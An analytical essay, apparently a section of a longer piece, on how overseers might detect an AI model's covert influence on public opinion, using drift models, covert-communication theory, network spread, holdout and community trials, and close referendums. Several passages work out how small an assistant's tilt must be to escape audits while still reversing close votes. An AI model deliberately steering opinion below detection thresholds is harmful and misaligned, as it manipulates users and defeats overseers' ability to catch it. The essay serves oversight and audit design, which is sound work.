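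Investigators also need the conversation to still exist. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited period, so to study changes over the previous year, Sharma and colleagues had to use conversations that users had rated, which the company keeps for longer. If a pension fund fails five years after the advice, the conversation may no longer be available to replay.

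## Small effects that accumulate over time

Slow drift is a change in users' views or habits that builds up from many small effects. A resident who talks to the assistant about traffic every day might come to support a congestion charge over a year, even though no single conversation changed their view much. Drift leaves investigators no event, such as a pension fund's failure, to trace back to the advice people received.

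How far a user drifts depends on how much each conversation adds and how much of the earlier shift survives. Suppose each conversation adds δ, and a share *r* of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. After *k* conversations, the total is

$$S_k=\delta\,\frac{1-r^k}{1-r}$$

which approaches δ/(1 − *r*) as *k* grows. Take a δ of 0.02 standard deviations. If residents' opinions follow a normal distribution and half of them support the charge, a shift of that size raises support from 50% to 50.8%.

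| Share that survives (*r*) | Shift after 1 conversation | Shift after 20 | Eventual shift | Chance that a long trial flags the eventual shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 89% |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.40 | over 99% |

The last column assumes 2,000 users in each group. A one-conversation trial of the same size would flag the assistant only about 10% of the time in every row, including the bottom one, where the assistant eventually raises support for the charge from 50% to about 66%. A one-conversation trial with about 39,000 users in each group could detect the first step, but the overseer still couldn't tell from it whether the total will stop at 0.04 or 0.4.

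Short tests therefore miss drift, but longer tests of outcomes can still detect it. When *r* is 0.95, the total reaches the minimum detectable effect within five conversations. A long trial also restores the trade-off between influence and detection. To keep its chance of being flagged at about 10%, the assistant would have to limit the accumulated shift to 0.02 standard deviations by cutting each step to about 0.001.

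In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with GPT-4o shifted people's opinions on British political issues, and between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. If the effect fades at a steady rate, having one such conversation a month eventually produces about 1.6 to 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation. With one every day, about 97% of the shift remains from one day to the next, and the total effect eventually reaches 30 to 35 times that of a single conversation.

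Those multiples are probably too high for most daily users. They are based on the assumption that the thirtieth conversation moves a person as much as the first, though by then the assistant may have run out of new arguments. Changes in opinion may also fade quickly at first and then level off, which a single follow-up can't show.

### The square-root law

Radio engineers have studied a similar problem, in which a sender hides a faint signal from a warden who monitors every transmission. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) proved the square-root law for this problem in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*. The warden measures a noisy channel *n* times to decide whether anyone is sending. The sender can keep the warden close to guessing while sending a number of bits proportional to √*n*. If the number of bits grows faster than that, then as *n*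 increases, either the warden becomes certain to notice or the receiver can't reliably read the message.

The same reasoning applies to comments on the congestion charge if the overseer sees all *n* of them and knows that support would otherwise be 50%. With a small tilt *t*, each comment adds about 2*t*² to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance for all *n* comments is then at most about *t*√*n*. To keep that distance below a fixed level ε, the assistant can set

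$$t=\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt n},\qquad\text{which adds}\qquad nt=\varepsilon\sqrt n$$

supportive comments in total. At ε = 0.1, the false-alarm and miss rates of any test add up to at least about 0.9.

| Comments watched | Tilt (points) | Extra supportive comments |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 100 |
| 100 million | 0.001 | 1,000 |

The tilt per comment falls towards zero, but the total keeps growing. An assistant can't do much better than this, because chance alone makes the number of supportive comments out of *n* vary by about √*n*/2, and any excess that grows faster than √*n* eventually becomes detectable.

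Under the law, if the audit grows with the traffic, as it does when an overseer watches everything, a hundredfold increase in traffic allows only a tenfold increase in hidden influence, compared with a hundredfold increase if the audit stays the same size.

A warden who doesn't know when to look has a harder task. *Bounds on Covert Capacity with Sub-Exponential Random Slot Selection* (Wang, Arumugam and Bloch, 2024) studies a sender who chooses one of *L* time slots at random, each with room for *n* symbols. The amount the sender can hide grows roughly as √(*n* log *L*), as long as *L* grows more slowly than exponentially with *n*. Going from 100 slots to 10,000 lets the sender hide only about 40% more. An overseer who doesn't know in which month an assistant leaned towards the charge may be at a similarly modest disadvantage.

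This is only an analogy, because the radio proofs cover independent noise with known statistics, whereas residents talk to each other and remember earlier conversations. Radio communication also requires a receiver who can decode the message, which an assistant doesn't need in order to change what people do. Memory may even make drift easier to detect than the law implies, because if influence accumulates in each user, later comments contain more evidence than earlier ones.

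### When the baseline moves

The square-root law depends on the warden knowing how much noise to expect. Bash, Goeckel and colleagues explain in *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) that if the noise level fluctuates at random, the amount of hidden information can grow in proportion to *n*, because the warden has no constant baseline.

Uncertainty about the noise level isn't enough on its own to break the square-root law. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier result in which the warden starts without knowing the noise level but can listen to many periods. The warden learns the level from the periods when nobody is sending, and the law holds again. The paper then adds a jammer, a transmitter that changes its power at random from one period to the next, so quiet periods no longer reveal the noise level in the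 period the warden is checking. The sender can then use constant power however long the message is and stay hidden even from the best possible detector.

Normal changes in public opinion can hide the assistant's influence, much as the jammer hides a signal. Suppose support for the congestion charge averages 50% without the assistant, but news and fuel prices move it up or down by about two points each month. An overseer who sees one month's comments and finds 51% support can't tell whether the extra point came from the assistant or from ordinary variation. Even with unlimited comments from that month, the false-alarm and miss rates of any test would add up to at least 0.8. Among a million comments, the assistant could add 10,000 supportive ones and still be this hard to detect.

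The trade-off still holds in a weaker form. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) finds that the sender's rate approaches zero as the acceptable chance of detection does. To keep the sum of the overseer's error rates at 0.98, the assistant in the example would have to cut its tilt to about a tenth of a point. Collecting more comments from the same month wouldn't force it to use a smaller tilt. More months of data would help the overseer if opinion moved independently each month. In that case, a year of steady one-point tilts would lower the minimum sum of error rates from 0.8 to about 0.4. But if opinion drifts without returning to its earlier level, even a long record may not separate the assistant's effect from other influences on opinion.

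A randomly chosen control group normally solves this problem, because both groups read the same news in the same month. This works only as long as the assistant's influence stays within the group that uses it.

### Bias that spreads between users

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied how a bias might spread when people share text that an assistant helped them write. They gave nine language models human-written arguments and social media posts on 13 contested topics, such as abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. They instructed the models to turn the arguments into posts or improve the existing posts while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Automated classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

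The edits moved posts in consistent directions, even though the main analysis excluded posts that had switched sides. Google's Gemma 3 made posts more favourable on every topic except atheism. Other models leaned in largely similar directions, so an overseer who used one as the baseline for another could miss much of the bias.

The opinions the models expressed when asked only roughly predicted the bias in their edits, with a correlation of 0.41 across models and topics. For example, the models expressed favourable opinions of atheism but tended to edit posts against it.

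To study what happens next, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of how opinions spread. Each person repeatedly updates their opinion to a weighted average of the one they started with and the ones they read from others. Their starting opinion has weight λ, which measures stubbornness, and the opinions they read have weight 1 − λ. The AI edits those opinions before they are read, moving each one part of the way towards a fixed point. The share of the writer's opinion that survives the edit is *m*, a number between 0 and 1, so a lower *m* means heavier editing.

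The one-off bias is the average change from editing everyone's original opinion once. If all users are equally stubborn and the influence each person receives and exerts balances out, the final shift in average opinion is the one-off bias multiplied by

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda+(1-\lambda)(1-m)}$$

At λ = 0.3 and *m* = 0.9, this is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9. Suppose average support is 50 on a 100-point scale and the edits pull opinions towards 80. Editing everyone's opinion once moves the average by 3 points, but the final shift is about 5.7 points.

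The bias builds up across the network much as it does in a single user. In the first round, readers give weight 0.7 to the edited posts, so the average opinion moves by 0.7 times the one-off bias. In each later round, 63% of the existing shift survives (0.9 × 0.7) and the edits add another 0.7 times the one-off bias. The total reaches 1.14 times the one-off bias after two rounds, 1.42 after three, and eventually 1.9. If people are more stubborn, the network can shrink the bias instead. At λ = 0.5 and the same *m*, the total eventually reaches only about 0.9 times the one-off bias.

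Amplification makes an undetected bias more harmful, but it does little to help an assistant escape the trade-off. If the assistant edits a tenth as strongly, with *m* at 0.99 instead of 0.9, the amplification factor rises to about 2.3, but the assistant's final effect still falls by about 88%. Premise 5, that harm grows roughly in proportion to the change, therefore holds fairly well in this model, at least when the harm depends on average opinion rather than on a narrow vote.

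Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the spread of edited posts on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users with 1.7 million connections. They based the edits on their measurements of Gemma 3 and assumed that 60% of users had it edit all their posts. On abortion, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. This was the largest ratio across many combinations of stubbornness and starting opinion. The shift itself can still be small if the one-off bias is tiny.

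Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated the changes in opinion on a real Twitter network. They did not measure whether users changed their minds, and no human participants decided whether to accept the edits. The public summary by Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026), *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, has a stronger headline than this evidence supports, although its text attributes the gradual shift in opinion to simulations. The editing bias is well supported for the models tested, but the factors of 1.9 and 8.9 depend on the opinion model being right. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study of users on a real platform.

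### Comparison groups that hear from users

If influence spreads between people, it also reaches the control group. Suppose the assistant edits the posts of half the population in the example above, the other half never uses it, and everyone reads everyone else's posts. By the same formula, average opinion moves from 50 to about 53.1. Both halves move equally because they read the same mixture of edited and unedited posts, so an overseer who compares them will find almost no difference.

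Comparing the two halves' posts shows only part of the effect. Users' posts average 55.8 after editing and non-users' posts average 53.1, a gap of 2.7 points. That is less than half of the 5.8-point change from the original average. The smaller gap is harder to detect, and even a very large comparison would underestimate the change.

Assistants that persuade their own users directly create a milder version of the problem. Suppose the congestion charge assistant raises support among its users by six points, and those users then talk to friends and colleagues in the control group, whose support rises by two. The measured difference between the groups is then four points. Even careful random assignment doesn't prevent these conversations.

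People who have not been exposed to AI are also becoming harder to find. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that 33% of 2,028 UK adults surveyed had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Many others will have used it for work or read text that it helped to write. People in a control group can stop using one assistant during a trial, but they will have been exposed to AI before it began.

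That earlier exposure can hide drift completely. Once a user has reached the eventual shift of 0.4 standard deviations, each new conversation only replaces what has faded since the last one, so a trial that measures opinions before and after a month of normal use finds no change. The overseer has to take the assistant away to see the influence. If *r* is 0.95, about 0.26 standard deviations of the shift will fade over a period in which the user would normally have had 20 conversations.

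### Evidence from longer studies

Kirk and colleagues ran one of the few large trials that can separate the effects of repeated exposure from those of a single conversation. They altered the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, to make five versions whose behavior ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. In this trial, 2,028 people talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a parallel trial, another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the final questions a month later. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a version.

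After the month of daily conversations, people who used the warmer versions were 5.8 points more inclined on a 100-point scale to seek AI companionship in future than people who used the colder ones. They also believed more strongly, by 4.9 points, that AI systems really are conscious. In the single-conversation trial, the differences were 1.3 and 0.9 points, and neither was statistically significant. A developer who ran only that trial could have concluded that the model's warmth had no lasting effect on either outcome.

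Gausen, whose team ran the study, says influence can increase with repeated exposure. The results support this for some outcomes but not others. After a week, people with the warmer versions saw their AI as more of a friend, and that difference then stayed about the same. People also found the warmer versions more engaging, but that difference shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth.

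The comparison between the two trials is weaker evidence than the comparisons within them, because Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to the trials. The effect of the single conversation also had a month to fade before the final questions, so dividing one trial's effect by the other's wouldn't show how much each session added. The figures compare all the warmer versions with all the colder ones, which probably overstates the effect of using a warm model instead of an ordinary one.

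*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured how long the effect of one conversation lasts. It is the source of 2026 reports that chatbots can change people's moral views for at least two weeks. In the experiment, 53 people rated from 1 to 9 how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change the rating and four with one that avoided the moral question. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the person's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

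Of the 53 participants, 47 returned about two weeks later. When the chatbot had argued for leniency, their average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and was 6.81 at the follow-up. Average ratings of the other acts were 5.58, 5.55 and 5.38 at the same three points. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the difference between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant. The data are consistent with a lasting effect but are too few to show whether it grew.

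A statistical artefact could also create the pattern the chatbot was designed to produce, because unusually high ratings tend to fall when people rate the same thing again, and unusually low ones tend to rise. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this out. The participants were mostly young people recruited through a university in Hong Kong. An overall shift in how severely they wanted to punish the acts had disappeared after two weeks. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that they hadn't noticed the attempt to persuade them.

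Each person discussed an act only once, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether effects accumulate. Its results do suggest that *r* can be high for some moral judgements, even over two weeks, whereas well over half of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions had disappeared after a month. An overseer therefore can't safely apply a value of *r* from one topic to another.

Longer studies also lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and reached only 439, or 37%, about a year later. If a trial of drift started with 2,000 people in each group and kept the same share, the smallest effect it could reliably detect would rise from 0.09 to about 0.15 standard deviations. It could still easily detect a shift of 0.4 standard deviations.

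A greater danger is that residents who dislike the congestion charge tire of an assistant that favours it and drop out. Support among the remaining users would then rise even if nobody had changed their mind. The Character.AI study used a statistical correction for this, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people leave.

Some studies have too small a comparison group. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) followed people after AI-assisted political arguments, but it used most of its sample to compare types of AI dialogue, so its group without AI was too small to provide a reliable baseline over time.

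### Holdout groups

The most direct way to detect drift is a holdout group, a random set of users whom the company keeps on the baseline for months or years while everyone else uses the normal assistant. If a company with 100 million users held out 1% of them and could record the outcome for everyone, it could detect an accumulated shift of about 0.003 standard deviations. When *r* is 0.95, steps of less than 0.0002 standard deviations per conversation add up to a shift of that size, and steps that small are far too small for any practical one-conversation trial to detect.

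The holdout has to last long enough for a gap to develop between the groups. At *r* = 0.95, the gap reaches 90% of its final size after about 45 conversations, which is about a month and a half for a daily user. At *r* = 0.99, it takes about 230 conversations, which is more than four years for someone who uses the assistant once a week.

Keeping the baseline comparable for that long is difficult. If the company leaves the holdout group on an old model while everyone else gets better ones, the groups will differ in the quality of their answers as well as in any slant. The company can avoid this by giving the holdout group the current model with a neutral prompt, but the comparison will then miss any slant that the prompt fails to remove. Users may also take some of their conversations to a competitor. If they take half, and the competitor's assistant has the same slant, the measured gap will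 be roughly half the real one.

A holdout group doesn't stop influence from spreading either, because the friends, colleagues and online contacts of a random 1% of users will nearly all use the normal assistant. Comparing the two groups then measures how much more the assistant affects its own users than the people around them. In the editing example, that difference in opinion was close to zero.

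### Assigning whole communities

An overseer can keep more of the influence inside one group by assigning whole towns, schools or companies to either the normal assistant or the baseline. Neighbours who talk to each other are then mostly in the same condition. The comparison also captures the amplified effect, because the assistant can shift opinion across the whole town.

The cost is a much less sensitive test. Residents of one town share a local newspaper, a bus network and a history, so their opinions are correlated. With *b* residents per town and a correlation of ρ between them, the effective sample is smaller than the actual one by a factor of

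$$1+(b-1)\rho$$

Suppose the overseer assigns 20 towns to each condition and surveys 1,000 residents in each town. At a correlation of only 0.01, this factor is about 11, so the 20,000 residents in each condition provide as much information as about 1,800 independent ones. The minimum detectable effect on support for the congestion charge rises from 1.4 points to about 4.6. Surveying every resident would lower it only to about 4.4 points, because the number of towns now limits the survey's precision.

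A test with a threshold of 4.6 points would still easily detect drift that raised support from 50% to 66%. It would miss subtler drift, and it would understate the effect if residents heard from people elsewhere. Someone in a baseline town can read edited posts from across the country, and the Twitter network in the simulations has no town boundaries. To measure influence on national opinion, an overseer would need to assign whole countries, which leaves very few units to compare.

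### Archived baselines

Records made before an assistant became widespread aren't affected by later exposure to it. Old surveys and comments to a local council, for example, show what residents believed and wrote at the time. But opinion may have changed since then for other reasons. If support for a congestion charge was 50% three years ago and is 56% now, the assistant might be responsible, or traffic might have got worse. Old records help most when the outcome was stable for years before the assistant arrived, and on contested topics it often wasn't.

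The overseer can avoid that problem by giving today's assistant and an archived version the same prompts on the same day, so changes in public opinion don't affect the comparison. This can reveal a tilt that grew over successive updates. Suppose each of ten updates adds half a point of tilt, and the overseer compares each version only with the one before, using 2,000 users per group. At least one comparison raises a flag about 47% of the time, hardly more than the 40% for ten harmless updates. If the overseer compares the latest version directly with the original, the tilt is five points and the chance of a flag is 89%.

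The archive has to include the instructions a company adds to its model. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated a feature on the social network X that uses the Grok model to explain posts, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations supported the stance of anti-abortion posts more often than that of pro-choice posts, by an estimated 24 percentage points. Most of the gap came from an instruction to challenge mainstream narratives, one of the four guidelines in X's prompt. An overseer who had saved only the model would have missed that source of bias.

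Replaying prompts on an archived model shows how the text has changed, but not how far users have drifted. To measure that, the overseer has to give the archived version to real users, but the newer version's bias may already have influenced them. If so, the trial has to run until enough of that influence has faded.

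## Small effects that decide close collective outcomes

Drift causes harm as it grows, but a tiny shift can decide a close vote even if it never grows. Suppose the city holds a referendum on the congestion charge. A million people vote, and without the assistant the charge would lose by half a point, 497,500 votes to 502,500. If 2,501 people switch from no to yes, the charge passes.

Passing the charge requires changing slightly more than a quarter of a percentage point of the vote, or about one voter in 400. A tilt of 0.2 points changes 2,000 votes but not the result, while a tilt of 0.26 points changes the result, just as a tilt of six points would. Premise 5, that harm grows roughly in proportion to the change, therefore fails here. The assistant could give up about 96% of its six-point influence and still get the charge passed.

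A test with 2,000 people in each group would flag a quarter-point tilt about 5.3% of the time, compared with 5% for a harmless assistant. Detecting the tilt with 80% power would take about 627,000 people in each group, which is more than the number of voters in the city. The number needed rises steeply as the margin shrinks.

| Winning margin (points) | Shift that produces a tie (points) | People needed in each group |
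|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 6,300 |
| 2 | 1 | 39,200 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 627,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 15.7 million |

Some real margins are even smaller. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of Florida in 2000, where George W. Bush won the state by 537 votes, less than 0.01% of those cast, and so won the presidency. If 269 of his voters had switched to Al Gore, Gore would have won. An overseer would need more than 1.5 billion people in each group to detect a shift that small.

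### When nobody knows the margin

An assistant that plans its influence can't know the margin this precisely before the vote, so any tilt has only some chance of changing the result. Suppose the forecast margin is zero, with a standard deviation of four points. A quarter-point tilt then has about a 5% chance of changing who wins, and a half-point tilt about a 10% chance. For small tilts, expected harm is therefore roughly proportional to influence, and premise 5 holds on average.

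The smallest tilts are the most effective for their size. A six-point tilt has about a 50% chance of changing the result, because the side it favours would have won anyway the other half of the time. Cutting the tilt from six points to a quarter of a point removes 96% of the influence but only 90% of the chance of changing the result. Across 100 votes like this one, an assistant with a quarter-point tilt would reverse about five, without needing to know which ones.

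### The Facebook voting experiments

A large platform can detect effects that outside researchers can't. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Bond and colleagues randomly divided the 61 million adults in the US who visited Facebook into three groups. About 60 million saw a message that encouraged them to vote and showed pictures of friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. About 611,000 saw the message without the pictures, and about 613,000 saw no message. The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public records of who had voted.

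The message with the pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, while the message without them had no measurable effect. Bond and colleagues estimated that the experiment added about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through the influence of close friends. The second figure is less certain, because the effect per friend was only a little larger than chance could have produced.

An outside team would need roughly 250,000 people in each group to detect a 0.39-point effect reliably. Even the Facebook experiment, with a standard error of 0.17 points, had only about a 31% chance of detecting a quarter-point effect. Only 1% of users were in the group that saw no message, and the researchers could match only about a tenth of all users to voting records. If Facebook had shown the message to half of the matched users and not to the other half, the minimum detectable effect would have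 fallen from about 0.5 points to about 0.1.

*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) describes a repeat of the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, which had the same problem. The researchers matched 15 million users to voting records, but only about 150,000 of them were in the control group. Turnout was 0.17 percentage points higher among people assigned to see the messages, which was not statistically significant. Adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010 raised the estimate to 0.24 points, which was significant. The adjustment barely narrowed the margin of error, so the result became significant mainly because the estimate rose.

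The control group was small because the researchers wanted most users to have the same experience on election day. A company auditing a popular assistant would have a similar reason to keep its comparison group small. Even if the other group is very large, the comparison group needs about 314,000 people to detect a quarter-point shift in an evenly split vote.

### What AI does to political opinions

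Neither Facebook experiment involved AI. Researchers have since measured how chatbots affect political views, but in most of the large trials they instructed the model to persuade, so the results are weak evidence of how an ordinary assistant behaves.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested models close to their default settings. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed a policy topic, and the rest talked about travel. The only instruction to the models in the policy discussions was to keep their name and maker secret.

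After the policy discussions, people's answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale for questions about US politics, and by 1.30 points for questions about how chatbots should behave. These figures count movement in either direction, so they don't measure net shifts in public opinion. Some of the movement may come from people answering the same question slightly differently the second time.

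The net shifts tended to go in the same direction as those in earlier deliberative polls, where a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues before answering again. Hewitt and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' influence was broadly beneficial. But a shift can decide a close vote whether or not it is beneficial.

The six models had similar effects, with no significant overall difference between them, but this is weak evidence that they lean equally. Only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so a comparison of two models on one topic that didn't adjust for earlier opinions could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more.

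A smaller trial did find a net shift on one topic. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people in the UK either recorded their views on feminism or discussed the topic aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. When the researchers gave the model no stance, it still moved people 0.37 points on an 11-point scale towards the view that feminism has not gone far enough. OpenAI has since retired the model, and other topics may differ, but the result shows that a model can move average opinion without being told to.

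Models produce larger shifts when told to persuade. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which models argued for a candidate in the US, Canadian or Polish elections. Participants said before and after the conversation how they would vote if the election were that day. The share choosing Kamala Harris rose by 2.1 points after conversations with a model that supported her, and Donald Trump's share rose by 1.4 points after conversations with one that supported him. In Canada, the model that supported Mark Carney raised his share by 5.0 points.

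The US models also raised the stated likelihood of voting among their candidate's existing supporters by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. A supporter who votes instead of staying home changes the margin by one vote, half as much as someone who switches sides. All of these results come from surveys, and Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

The other large trial from late 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured opinions on policy instead of voting intentions. So did most of the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford. Models told to persuade moved people's agreement with UK policy proposals by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched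 the issues and could win cash prizes, moved it by 8.3 points.

People's opinions don't reliably predict their votes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether conversations led 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions or donate money, and warns that effects on attitudes don't always match effects on behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that conversations packed with information, which changed opinions most in their own experiments, are less effective at getting people to act. They say that effects on which candidate people choose still need testing.

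An overseer who could measure voting intentions would easily catch an assistant that campaigned as hard as these models. Detecting a five-point effect like the one in Canada takes only about 1,570 people in each group. An assistant with a slight default lean would be harder to catch, and none of these trials was large enough to detect a quarter-point shift.

### How far a close vote can be protected

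An overseer usually knows a referendum's date and question months in advance, which leaves time to test the assistant on that question. But nobody knows the margin until the count, so the overseer can't match the size of the audit to it and has to choose which margins to protect. If an audit shows that an assistant used by every voter has a tilt below half a point, that tilt can't have reversed any vote decided by more than a point, though closer results would remain in doubt.

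An audit needs far fewer people if it adjusts for their earlier answers. Lin and colleagues made this adjustment in their US experiment, which had over 2,300 participants, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The standard error of the difference in support for Harris between the two groups was about 0.7 points, compared with the roughly 2.1 expected from an unadjusted comparison of two evenly split groups. At that precision, an overseer could detect a quarter-point shift with about 65,000 people in each group instead of 627,000. The reduction would be smaller in an audit lasting weeks, because people's intentions also change for other reasons.

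At that precision, an overseer could detect a quarter-point shift with about 65,000 people in each group instead of 627,000. The reduction would be smaller in an audit lasting weeks, because people's intentions also change for other reasons.

An assistant that reaches few voters has to influence each of them more. If only a fifth of voters use it, it has to shift its users' vote by 1.25 points to move the whole vote by a quarter of a point. An overseer can detect a shift of that size with about 25,000 users in each group, even without adjusting for earlier choices. The trade-off between influence and detection is therefore weakest for an assistant that nearly everyone uses.

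Effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment, the AI had raised donations to a charity, but about four and a half months later the researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new donation. Fading reduces the influence of conversations held long before a vote, but it doesn't protect against those held in the last week, and it doesn't help much if people keep returning to the same assistant.

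Rival campaigns could offset the assistant's influence only by responding to it, because the half-point margin already reflects whatever they would have done anyway. They are unlikely to respond to influence they haven't noticed.

Giving both sides the same AI may not cancel the effect either. When Frantzi and colleagues told GPT-4o to maintain that feminism has not gone far enough, it moved people 0.96 points in that direction, but when told to maintain the opposite, it moved them only 0.38 points the other way. If equal numbers of people talked to each version, average opinion would still move by about 0.3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that companies supplying AI to both sides could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

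### Who could run an audit this large

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to recruit the largest samples that their participant pool, schedule and budget allowed, and got 6,923 people to persuade across four experiments. Only the company that runs the assistant could realistically do an audit with 627,000 people in each group.

The company still wouldn't know how those users voted. Some US states publish who voted, and *Yahtzee* describes a way to combine such records with Facebook data while keeping users anonymous. But the ballot is secret, so an audit of vote choice would have to rely on survey answers from hundreds of thousands of people.

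The company could get round this by assigning whole districts to the assistant or the baseline and comparing the official vote counts. If support, after adjusting for earlier elections, varies between districts with a standard deviation of three points, detecting a quarter-point shift would take about 2,260 districts in each condition, which is possible only in a large country. People would also talk across district borders, which would blur the comparison. And if one version did favour one side, the company would be experimenting on a real election.

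Under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request data from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, which include negative effects on elections and civic debate.

This right covers an assistant only if it is, or is part of, a designated service. Researchers could use the right to request the results of a comparison the company had already run, but Article 40 doesn't let them order the company to assign users at random. With ordinary usage records alone, they would struggle to separate the assistant's influence from the political differences between people who use it and people who don't.
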